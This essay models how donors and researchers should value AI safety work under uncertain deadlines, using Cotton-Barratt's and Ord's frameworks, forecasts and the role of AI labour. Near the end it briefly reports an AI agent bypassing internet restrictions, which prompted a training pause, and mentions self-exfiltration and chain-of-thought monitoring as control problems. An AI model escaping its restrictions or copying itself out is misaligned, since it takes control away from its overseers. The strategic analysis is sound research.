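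In the model, they do cancel. Suppose the fast-growing field works through a list of $1 million tasks, starting with the most promising. It has finished 130 tasks and will have finished 13,000 by the deadline. A donor who pays for task 131 today may well fund an important discovery. But the people who would have paid for task 131 now pay for task 132, those after them pay for task 133, and so on. By the deadline, the field has finished 13,001 tasks instead of 13,000. A donor who waits until the last year and pays for task 13,001 gets the same result.

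Only the total work done by the deadline affects the odds of success. A year of one researcher's work adds one researcher-year to that total whether ten people or a thousand are working that year, even though it is a larger share of the year's work when there are only ten.

The argument assumes that later workers can move on to the next task, and that early work doesn't change how much work they do. The second reader accepted that early work would count for more if it made the field grow, as it might for cultured meat, but doubted that it had this effect in AI safety.

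But the first reader's example went beyond the general claim. In it, AI risks might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and much of the safety research happens after the first twenty. A researcher who starts now could then contribute a larger share of the relevant work if the risks arrive in ten years. The reply about easy tasks does not apply here, because people who start after the deadline cannot do any of the tasks in time.

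### When nobody knows the deadline

Suppose a field has spent $100 million and that total grows continuously at 30 percent a year, so the field now spends $30 million a year. Solving the problem could take anything up to $100 billion. The deadline has a 20 percent chance of being three years away and an 80 percent chance of being twenty years away. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Cotton-Barratt.

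| | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total effort by then | $246 million | $40 billion |
| Percentage points added by $1 million | 0.059 | 0.00036 |
| The same, multiplied by the probability | 0.0118 | 0.0003 |

On average, an extra $1 million today raises the chance of success by 0.012 percentage points. About 98 percent of that increase comes from the early deadline, although the late one is four times as likely. The early deadline would account for half of the increase even if its probability were 0.6 percent.

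Cotton-Barratt, who writes r for total spending, advises comparing the expected values of 1/r. In this example, the average of 1/r corresponds to a single total of $1.2 billion. The probability-weighted average of the two possible totals, $246 million and $40 billion, is about $32 billion. Dividing by that average gives 0.00045 percentage points, which is 27 times too small. Counting only the $100 million spent so far makes the donation look twelve times as valuable as it is.

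Averaging the reciprocals also weakens the objection that future effort shouldn't be counted because nobody can forecast spending twenty years ahead. If the late total were forty times larger than assumed, the result would stay close to 0.012. If it were forty times smaller, the result would roughly double, to 0.023. A donor who sees a real chance of an early deadline can therefore make do with a very poor forecast of distant spending. The probability of the early deadline matters much more, since doubling it to 40 percent also doubles the result.

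With a deadline, the date of a donation also matters. A plan to spend $1 million in year four can help only if the deadline is late, so it adds about 0.0003 percentage points to the chance of success, about a fortieth of what spending the money now would add. Money spent now counts towards the totals for both the early and late deadlines, while people who join after year three cannot help with the early one.

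*Broad timelines* (Ord 2026) makes a related calculation for long projects. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI, by which he means AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, will arrive within five years. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps 80 percent of the value it would have without that danger. In the example above, waiting until year four also gives up a 20 percent chance, but it loses 98 percent of the value. The difference comes from crowding, which Ord treats separately. He notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. It matters far more when cumulative effort grows at 30 percent a year.

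Donors can also invest their money while they wait, which is a reason to spend later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple model of this choice. All donors to AI safety share one pot of capital. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They don't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Both follow log-normal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

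In the model, if the median date for AGI is a decade away, the best plan is to spend 5 percent of the capital a year in the first decade. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. Nearer deadlines therefore call for faster spending even when money earns a return. The rates depend heavily on the value the model assigns to money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier version that assigned it no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions the entire remaining budget. The model has no outside funders, so it cannot show how their future spending should affect the decision.

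### Deadlines and speed-ups are connected

If the deadline could fall in any of many years, a donor can use the speed-up of 1/R(n) of a year to calculate how much the odds improve. The speed-up prevents the catastrophe only if the deadline falls in the time gained.

Let d(n) be the chance that the deadline falls in year n, and p(n) the chance that the solution would otherwise arrive in that year. If the two are independent, then:

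extra chance of success per dollar = sum over all years n of p(n) × d(n) / R(n)

This has the same form as Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of an earlier solution, with d(n) in place of the yearly benefit B(n). Under the log-uniform prior, p(n) is the year's spending multiplied by the chance of success per dollar, or R(n) / (Z(n) ln(y/z)). Annual spending cancels, leaving:

extra chance of success per dollar = sum over all years n of d(n) / (Z(n) ln(y/z))

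This is the deadline formula averaged over the possible dates. In the field from the last example, cumulative effort reaches about $2 billion in year ten, when annual spending is about $600 million. An extra $1 million brings a solution at that time forward by about 14.5 hours. If there is a 10 percent chance that the deadline falls in that year, the chance that it falls within those hours is 0.017 percent. The chance that the solution would otherwise have arrived that year is 4.3 percent. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 0.0007 percentage points in the chance of success. Dividing by the $2 billion total, and allowing for the 10 percent, gives the same figure.

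Because of this connection, this year's budget is sometimes the right denominator even for a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.01 percent chance of happening in each year of the next century, or about 1 percent in total. Since d(n) is constant, the sum depends on the total of 1/Z over the years. Under steady growth, that total is very close to 1/R(0), as it was for problems without a deadline. In this field, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by about 1.8 days on average, which lowers the risk by about one in two million.

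If the same 1 percent chance were concentrated in year twenty, the donation would do only about a thirteenth as much good, because the field would have done $40 billion of work before the danger could arrive. When the risk is spread evenly, some of it falls in the next few years, while the field is still small.

### Work aimed at early or late deadlines

So far, the assumption has been that the same million dollars helps whenever the deadline falls. But a donor may have to choose between work suited to an early deadline and work suited to a late one. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report compares the two for AI safety.

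The report calls the problem S if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L if it arrives 20 to 70 years from then. It omits later dates because current work is likely to matter less for them. If extra work today does not change how much others do, the value of work on S relative to work on L is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first ratio compares the probabilities of having to face each problem. The second compares the relevance of today's work to each, since research done long before a technology takes shape may address the wrong problem (Ord's nearsightedness). The third compares the total resources, past and future, that each problem will have received if it turns out to be the real one. L's total is the numerator because an extra dollar does less where the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt expected L to receive many times as much work, because people would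 have longer to do it and the world would be richer.

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The probabilities were discussed beforehand, and the other two ratios were not.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

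The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the sooner problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. This result depends on counting future effort. If both problems were going to receive the same total effort, the result would be 0.33, and extra work on the later problem would be worth about three times as much.

With the other two medians fixed, the soon problem is more valuable to work on whenever the later one will receive more than about three times as many resources. Four of the five respondents thought it would. But combining the lowest estimates for all three ratios gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other,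 so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical one in the other. A second model, in which work today makes the field grow, slightly favoured the later problem.

These inputs are now out of date. A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if human-level AI arrived within 70 years, it had only an 18 percent chance of arriving by 2035. Forecasters now expect it much sooner, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. Setting the probability ratio to 1 and keeping the other two ratios the same would raise the result from 3.3 to 15. But AI safety has also grown since 2015, so those two ratios may have changed as well.

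The resource ratio is also hard to measure because much research could help in either case. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing the report, asked what work on the soon problem would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting high-quality data on human values in case AI systems could learn them easily. He thought all of these might prove useless but could still be worth trying. Data on human values might also help with a later deadline, in which case it belongs in both totals.

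Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would naturally neglect the soon problem. People like to work on things that are close and concrete, which would draw them towards it. But they also dislike looking foolish, and if AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will probably appear to have wasted them. He thought the dislike of looking foolish might be stronger, which would keep the total for the soon problem low and make extra work on it more valuable.

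*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, revisits the comparison with different dates, using scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought agrees that governments and philanthropists will put more into preventing an AI takeover if they have longer to prepare. But it also considers how well the future would go if humanity avoided a takeover, which Cotton-Barratt left out. It estimates that such a future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very rapid transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control of the world. The estimates are guesses, and Forethought says it might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

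Under the 1/X rule, growth in total effort can easily outweigh a difference of 30 to 50 percent. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If total effort on AI takeover grew at that rate, it would be about two to six times as large after eight years, and extra work would be more effective under the earlier deadline by the same factor. This fits Forethought's view that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the short scenario.

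Forethought favours dates closer to 2035 for funders. New organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train, so a large sum may buy little useful work before 2027. The 1/X rule applies to effort that people can deliver by the deadline, and a total in dollars may not show how much that is.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists neglectedness first among the reasons to prepare for early dates. He adds that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse. However, many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some kinds of work need many years to succeed. He tentatively suggests planning for a date by which AGI has about a 30 percent chance of arriving, which is somewhat earlier than the median.

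### How much depends on logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate. The table varies how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls, but keeps his medians for probability and relevance and the tenfold difference in total resources.

| Value of an extra dollar at total X | Effect of a tenfold larger total | v(S)/v(L) |
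|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 0.33 |
| Proportional to 1/√X | Divides the value by 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Proportional to 1/X | Divides the value by 10 | 3.3 |
| Proportional to 1/X^1.5 | Divides the value by 32 | 10 |

The second row corresponds to the square-root relation that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields. If that relation holds for AI safety, the advantage of the soon problem almost disappears. The last row uses one version of the Pareto distribution in the Global Priorities Project's repost, with a shape parameter of 0.5, and assumes equal past effort on both problems. Large difficulties are less likely under that distribution than under the log-uniform prior, so the value of extra money falls faster as total spending grows. There is no obvious way to choose the shape parameter without evidence from solved problems.

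The same assumption can enter a cost-effectiveness estimate without anyone stating it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that keeping scale and tractability constant while resources rise implies that progress is logarithmic.

Knowing something about a problem's difficulty can matter even more than the shape of the curve. Suppose researchers in the two-deadline example learn that the problem needs at least $1 billion, and still consider every tenfold range from there to $100 billion equally likely. The field will have spent only $246 million in three years, so it will certainly miss the early deadline, even with an extra $1 million donation. The small total spent by then is therefore no longer a reason to prepare for the early deadline. The donation can help only with the late deadline, and its average value falls from 0.012 to 0.00043 percentage points.

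Delaney similarly argues that people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely may do better to plan for later dates, when the chance of success is higher. But someone confident that a field will solve its problem well before the late deadline has reason to concentrate on the early one.

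## Ord's view: what kind of work to do early and late

The deadline formula counts a year of research the same whether it comes first or last. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (3 July 2014), Ord argued instead that the value of an hour's work depends on when people do it, and that the best time differs between kinds of work. He gives no formula for neglectedness, but on his view a field can have almost no one working in it and still be the wrong place for more research today, because an early hour may do more good spent on recruiting or on working out what the field should study.

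Ord discusses five factors. Nearsightedness favours waiting, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early.

### Why early research may be worth less

To explain nearsightedness, Ord imagines a researcher who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk, or another part of the AI problem, mattered more. She may also find that policy to regulate AI research would have been more useful than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers were about to solve her problem themselves. In each case she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Ord does not blame her for failing to predict the future, but he thinks she exposed herself to avoidable bad luck.

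Discounting a piece of safety work because it "would have been done anyway" is a way of accounting for future effort. Dividing by the field's eventual total already accounts for later safety researchers, who would move on to the next task if this one were done, so adding the discount counts their effort twice. The discount makes sense if the people who would have done the work are not otherwise working on safety. For example, if mainstream AI researchers would have made a safety researcher's discovery while building a product, they will probably go on to another product instead, in which case her work adds very little to what the field achieves.

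The danger of studying the wrong thing affects the calculation differently. Cotton-Barratt weights resources by relevance before adding them up. Suppose a field has 100 researcher-years behind it and expects 10,000 more before the deadline, and that early work is a tenth as relevant as later work. The weighted total is 10,010 researcher-years instead of 10,100, which is almost the same. But an extra year of research today adds only a tenth of a year to the total, so the same researcher would do ten times as much good by doing that year of work later.

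### Work that pays off more when it comes early

Course setting means changing what a field or movement is trying to do. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists for one existential risk when it should be building up people with more general skills. Every year on the wrong course wastes more resources, so it helps to find the better course soon. Ord regarded his essay as course setting.

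Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, provided the gains need little upkeep. Political influence, better time management and education all count. Someone who is going to get a degree should usually do so at the start of their career, when they have more years left to use it. For an organisation, Ord thought it particularly important to reduce the risk of collapse.

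Growth comes from labour that produces more labour later. Someone who invests the earnings from an early hour at a few percent a year can buy about twice as much labour two or three decades later. A movement can grow faster, at double-digit rates, until the people most likely to be interested have joined. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. Over thirty years, that would take sustained growth of about 17 percent a year, although he expected growth to level off. He warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its core values or become more likely to fall apart.

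Serial depth matters when one stage of a project must be finished before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Deep research may work the same way, and if so, adding many researchers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh that against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

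If serial depth matters, total spending by the deadline overstates what a fast-growing field can do. In the opening example, the field spends half of its $13 billion in the last three years. A field that spent the same amount evenly over twenty years could complete more stages.

### A tenfold loss and a tenfold gain

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If he was comparing both with an hour of research done close to the danger, these estimates imply that an early hour of movement building was worth at least a hundred early hours of research. Dividing by $130 million instead of $13 billion in the opening example makes the same hundredfold difference. But Ord did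 not derive either of his estimates, and he suggested that quantitative models might bring large gains.

Ord advised doing more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the following decade, and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that. Money, political influence and committed supporters were worth accumulating in the meantime because they would be useful whichever risk turned out to matter most. Career advice might change over the decades in the same order, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

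In his 2014 essay, Ord allowed for some early research on specific risks. Such research might show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to study. It might also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and help the movement keep supporters, whom it will struggle to retain if it stays too abstract for long. Ord thought these benefits fitted his overall view, because in each case the early research is worth doing for its effect on the field's direction or growth.

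### If only five years remain

Ord's advice assumed that most of the risk from AI lay some 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. But an even chance by 2040 also implies a considerable chance that it arrives much sooner, and Ord did not plan for that in the essay.

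The table shows how some of the reasons for starting early change when five years remain instead of thirty. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Ord. The first two rows assume that no other useful work gets done in the meantime.

| | 30 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output needed to repay a year spent choosing a better course | 3% | 25% |
| Rise in output needed to repay a four-year PhD | 15% | 400% |
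| Labour that money invested at 3% a year can buy, compared with today | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Size of a movement growing 15% a year, compared with today | 66 times | 2 times |
| Latest start for research with three one-year stages | In 27 years | In 2 years |

The shorter period weakens the case for growth the most. To turn one hour of work into ten within five years, a movement would have to grow by almost 60 percent a year. A long education is also hard to justify, but a year of course setting can still be worthwhile if the field is badly off course. Work that must be done in sequence becomes more urgent, and research that needs six one-year stages can no longer finish in time.

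Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because a danger five years away is easier to see clearly than one thirty years away. Suppose research done five years early keeps half its value, and an hour of movement building produces two hours of later research. An hour of movement building is then worth four hours of early research, compared with a hundred on Ord's figures. The time needed to train the recruits could easily cancel the remaining advantage.

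### Risks that only people alive now can address

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's factors in his 2015 report, but drew a different conclusion from uncertainty about when a risk will arrive. Only people working now can do anything about risks that arrive early, while many people will be able to work on those that arrive late. Long preparations may also fail because of an earlier catastrophe or an unforeseen event. He thought these reasons for direct research might outweigh the greater leverage of movement building.

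He also described how the work would depend on when AI arrives. If AI is decades away, it makes sense to encourage people to consider careers in AI safety, even if this takes decades to produce results. If AI comes soon, researchers should work directly on problems such as value loading, which means giving an AI system the right values. They might also make assumptions about what the first powerful systems will look like, so that they solve at least some cases.

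We can compare these options using Ord's magnitudes and the two-deadline field from the previous section. It has a 20 percent chance of a deadline in three years and an 80 percent chance of one in twenty years. Suppose research done now has its full value if the deadline is early and a tenth of it if the deadline is late. Movement building is too slow to help with the early deadline, but each $1 million spent on it produces $10 million of research before the late one.

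| Percentage points added by $1 million | Early deadline | Late deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research now | 0.0118 | 0.00003 | 0.0118 |
| Movement building now | 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

Even with Ord's own estimates, research now is about four times as valuable as movement building. Movement building would be the better choice only if the early deadline had a probability below about 6 percent. But if each hour of movement building produces a hundred later hours, as Ord also thought possible, it is more than twice as valuable as research, and it stays ahead until the early deadline's probability reaches about 38 percent. A donor would therefore need a good estimate of how much growth an early hour produces, as well as of the date.

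Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with Ord about scenarios where AI arrives late. His numerical models led him to think that work aimed at those scenarios is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work. In *The Precipice*, Ord prioritized early risks, partly because he expected later risks to receive more resources as humanity grew more powerful and more people noticed the danger.

### Research that attracts researchers

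When the essay was cross-posted to the EA Forum from the Global Priorities Project, one reader doubted that a movement could grow first and do its research later. The reader argued that a movement attracts people who want to do research by doing interesting research, and that talking about research instead attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that concrete projects teach things that abstract planning cannot, and that a movement that puts off its main work may break up or lose its members' interest before starting it.

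The reader acknowledged that Ord had already made some of these points. But another comment in the same thread argued that early research also has direct value, because somebody has to do the work eventually. This affects which topic a researcher chooses. Someone who mainly wants to attract other researchers will look for questions that respected academics find interesting and can make progress on, while someone who wants to reduce the risk directly may prefer a dull question that is more likely to matter in the end.

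If a good early project both produces findings and draws people into the field, Ord's tenfold discount applies only to the findings. The project as a whole could be worth more than the same research done later.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the forum, revisited *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and asked readers whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One reader said it should have, because the community still lacks the talent and power needed to solve big problems. Another attributed their answer to their belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. The few readers who replied in writing gave opinions but did not estimate what extra growth would have achieved.

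### Planning for a date nobody knows

In *Broad timelines*, published on 19 March 2026, Ord no longer plans around a single period. His 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that people should prepare for the whole range, because experts disagree widely and the uncertainty is unlikely to go away before AI arrives.

Ord still recommends much of the work he favoured in 2014. Founding a research field or an organisation, training students and rising through a government department all take years, but he thinks they can have very large effects if there is time. His main example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that this has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also mentions AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field when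 they met ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what a new founder should expect.

Ord also keeps the idea of nearsightedness, as advice about work aimed at later dates. He points out that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. By 2035, the leading AI companies and the main technologies may have changed again, and nobody can know who will govern the United States. He therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on approaches tailored to present conditions and to be more open to ideas that would not work today.

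Ord's view of direct research has changed more. In 2014 he thought doing it early could reduce its value by nine-tenths or more. He now gives direct research extra weight because he expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected. Like Cotton-Barratt's reply, this reason depends on the chance that AI arrives before later researchers have done their work.

Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026, recorded on 2 July). He considers that loss small if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. In *Broad timelines*, he guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once timelines are considered.

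Ord recommends a portfolio that gives early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early dates. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, and he would like them to take on more projects that need five years or longer. In the interview he compares the problem to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

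Ord would have people specialise, so that no one has to prepare for every date. Those who can achieve something now would carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution would take it. He thinks the danger is that everyone will choose the same date and treat it as certain.

One reader of *Broad timelines* agreed that AI's arrival date is very uncertain but still thought most people should concentrate on early scenarios. The reader put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at about 50 percent. The reader also argued that early scenarios are riskier and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at late scenarios transfers less well. Another reader doubted that the field currently hedges properly, because many researchers study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone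 would solve them if AI came soon.

A 50 percent chance of AI within five years would halve the expected value of a five-year project, but Ord already allows for this loss. The case for focusing on early arrival therefore depends mainly on how much more an hour of work achieves if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. That difference depends partly on how much work others will do if AI arrives late.

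## Deadlines set by AI progress and the research AI will do before them

Many AI safety problems need to be solved before AI systems reach a certain level of ability, and the date when they will reach it is unknown. For example, developers need a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself onto outside computers before they build one that could do it, whether that happens in 2028 or 2048. Faster AI progress brings such a deadline forward.

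Faster AI progress removes the last years before the deadline, when a growing field does most of its work. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, the field in the opening example will have spent $13 billion by the time they arrive. If AI advances twice as fast and they arrive in ten years, the field will have spent only $1.3 billion. Assuming a solution could cost up to $1.3 trillion, the chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent, and an extra dollar becomes ten times as valuable.

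A pause in AI development adds time at the end, when the field is largest. An eleventh year adds about $335 million of work, eleven times this year's budget, and raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. A donor would have to give $335 million today to achieve as much. Because the pause raises total spending, it also reduces the value of an extra dollar by about a fifth.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026: *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Anthropic (2026) described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If such pauses delay dangerous systems by a month, the field gains about $25 million of work in the ten-year case, but it gains nothing if a competitor that did not pause builds those systems first.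 A law could hold back every developer it covers. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In July 2026 the combined forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction website, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047.

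The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. At the start of 2026, the group moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and predicted superintelligence for 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The group has updated its forecasts since then.

The table treats each date as the deadline for the field in the opening example, counting from late 2026.

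| Forecast | Year | Total effort by then | Extra chance of success from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | 2028 | $210 million | 1 in 1,900 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 2032 | $520 million | 1 in 4,800 |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project, early 2026) | 2034 | $820 million | 1 in 7,500 |
| AGI (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | $32 billion | 1 in 300,000 |

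The largest total is more than 150 times the smallest. Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could be dangerous long before it meets that standard. A donor has to decide which AI ability makes a problem urgent before picking a forecast. Someone who gives all four dates equal weight should average the last column, as with any uncertain deadline.

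People also disagree about which way the forecasts should move. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the faster forecasts overestimate what AI can do in practice. Many of these forecasts extrapolate from measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Naam points out that test tasks usually have answers that software can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

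Naam has only a few months of data, with little from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that expected dates for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, keep getting earlier.

### Which AI research belongs in the count

The same progress that brings a deadline forward also produces AI systems that can do safety research. If their work counts, the total work done by the deadline may grow even as the time left shrinks. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives four reasons why AI work may not count. Problems these reasons apply to are "non-puntable", meaning people can't safely leave them for later.

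Time-sensitive problems have to be solved by a certain date. For example, researchers must finish testing a new model before its launch, so AI systems that can't do the tests until a month after launch don't help.

Capability-sensitive problems have to be solved before AI reaches a certain level. To use human-level AI researchers safely, for example, developers may first need to monitor their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In that case, those researchers would arrive too late to develop the monitoring, even if AI progressed faster, though weaker systems could still contribute.

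The third reason is that AI may be unable to do the work or too untrustworthy to use for it. For example, according to the post, AI systems are bad at macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about humanity's future.

Finally, perhaps nobody will want to assign AI to the problem. The problem may be hard to explain, low in status or taboo, or solving it may go against the interests of AI developers.

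The post stops short of turning these reasons into a formula, but the 1/X rule suggests one. Let H be the human researcher-years devoted to a problem by the deadline and A the equivalent amount of AI labour, if it comes. Let q be the chance that it comes in time and is useful. Compared with a world that expects no AI labour at all, an extra year of human work keeps this share of its value:

share of value left = (1 − q) + q × H / (H + A)

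Suppose a problem will get 1,000 researcher-years from people and, if none of the four reasons applies, 9,000 from AI. If the AI labour is certain, an extra year of human work is worth 10 percent of what it would be worth without AI labour. If each reason instead has an independent 20 percent chance of applying, the chance that none applies is 41 percent, and the extra year is worth 63 percent. In practice the reasons overlap, so the chance that none applies would be somewhat higher.

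### Leaving questions for later

The possibility of AI labour matters greatly in AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. The field has few researchers and more open questions than they can answer. If AI multiplies their capacity a hundredfold in about five years, they can postpone any question that nobody needs to answer before then. They could now study how early AI systems will affect governments and the distribution of power, and later work out how to divide distant galaxies or what detailed laws people need for living with superintelligence.

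A brief first look at a question with a late deadline can still be worthwhile in case AI help does not arrive. It also makes sense to find out when the question will become urgent and to develop the concepts that AI systems will need to research it. People who have done a little of the work can better recognize a good answer, much as managers find it easier to hire for a job they have done themselves.

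The case for postponing weakens quickly when AI help is uncertain. As a rule of thumb, a 90 percent chance that AI will later do an overwhelming amount of work on a question cuts the value of working on it now tenfold. In the example with 1,000 human researcher-years and 9,000 from AI, it leaves 19 percent of the value, because even if the AI labour arrives, human work keeps a tenth of its value:

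0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.19

The table gives the share of value left for other chances and for a larger amount of AI labour.

| Chance that AI labour comes and counts | 9,000 researcher-years from AI | 99,000 researcher-years from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 90% | 19% | 11% |
| 99% | 11% | 2% |

If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will take over a question, the amount of AI labour makes almost no difference, and postponing the question is right only if another is at least about half as valuable before allowing for AI. Researchers' abilities and interests often create differences larger than a factor of two. Even a 90 percent chance doesn't justify ignoring late questions. With logarithmic returns, a community that faces two equally important questions should do about a tenth as much work on the one that AI will probably take over.

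It is hard to say how often the chance that AI will do the research in time exceeds 90 percent. Independent researchers may not have access to the best systems. Answers may be needed early because ideas take time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy. But very rapid progress could make many difficult tasks easy well before anyone has to act on the results. Before the industrial revolution, people could have predicted with some confidence that humanity would be much better at planning space travel by the time anyone went to the Moon. If AI would contribute 99,000 researcher-years, raising the chance from 90 to 99 percent cuts the remaining value from 11 to 2 percent.

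Work that helps only if AI labour fails to arrive should also be judged by how much it can achieve in that case. The world may then be in so much trouble that a little more research hardly helps, or it may depend heavily on the few people who prepared. The 19 percent falls to 14 percent if human work does half as much good there, and rises to 39 percent if it does three times as much.

Some preparation involves more than thinking. Monitoring for new diseases requires equipment and trained staff, and political coalitions take time to build. Extra AI labour shortly before the deadline is a poor substitute for starting such work early, as it is for other work with many steps that must be done in order.

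### Whether human and AI work add up or multiply

The formula above assumes that an hour of AI research can replace an hour of human research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, another short post, calls this the additive model. People do some of the research needed for alignment, AI does more, and success depends on the total. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly manage AI researchers, and the usefulness of the AI labour is limited by how well people can direct and judge it.

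If returns are logarithmic, the models give very different values to an extra unit of human work:

- If the work adds up, the total is H + A, and one more unit of human work is worth 1/(H + A), apart from a constant.
- If it multiplies, the total is H × A, whose logarithm is ln H + ln A. One more unit of human work is worth 1/H, however large A becomes.

With 1,000 researcher-years from people and 9,000 from AI, an extra human year is ten times as valuable under the multiplicative model as under the additive one. Under the multiplicative model, a forecast of AI labour has no effect on the value of human work. Future human work counts as before, because it is part of H.

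The experience of one reader of the post gives some support to the multiplicative model. This reader could get useful answers from language models only on subjects they already almost understood, because otherwise they couldn't recognise a wrong answer. The reader suggested that language models multiply competence, and that the result may be negative for some people.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a similar case for theoretical work, such as decision theory, that would take people decades to finish. People can use even an incomplete theory to tell future AI systems what to research, and the better they understand the theory, the better they can direct those systems. Without such unfinished work, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement.

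One critic of this argument thought short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Theoretical work takes time away from AI policy and the safety of existing systems, and a mistaken theory might send AI researchers in the wrong direction. The critic also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do.

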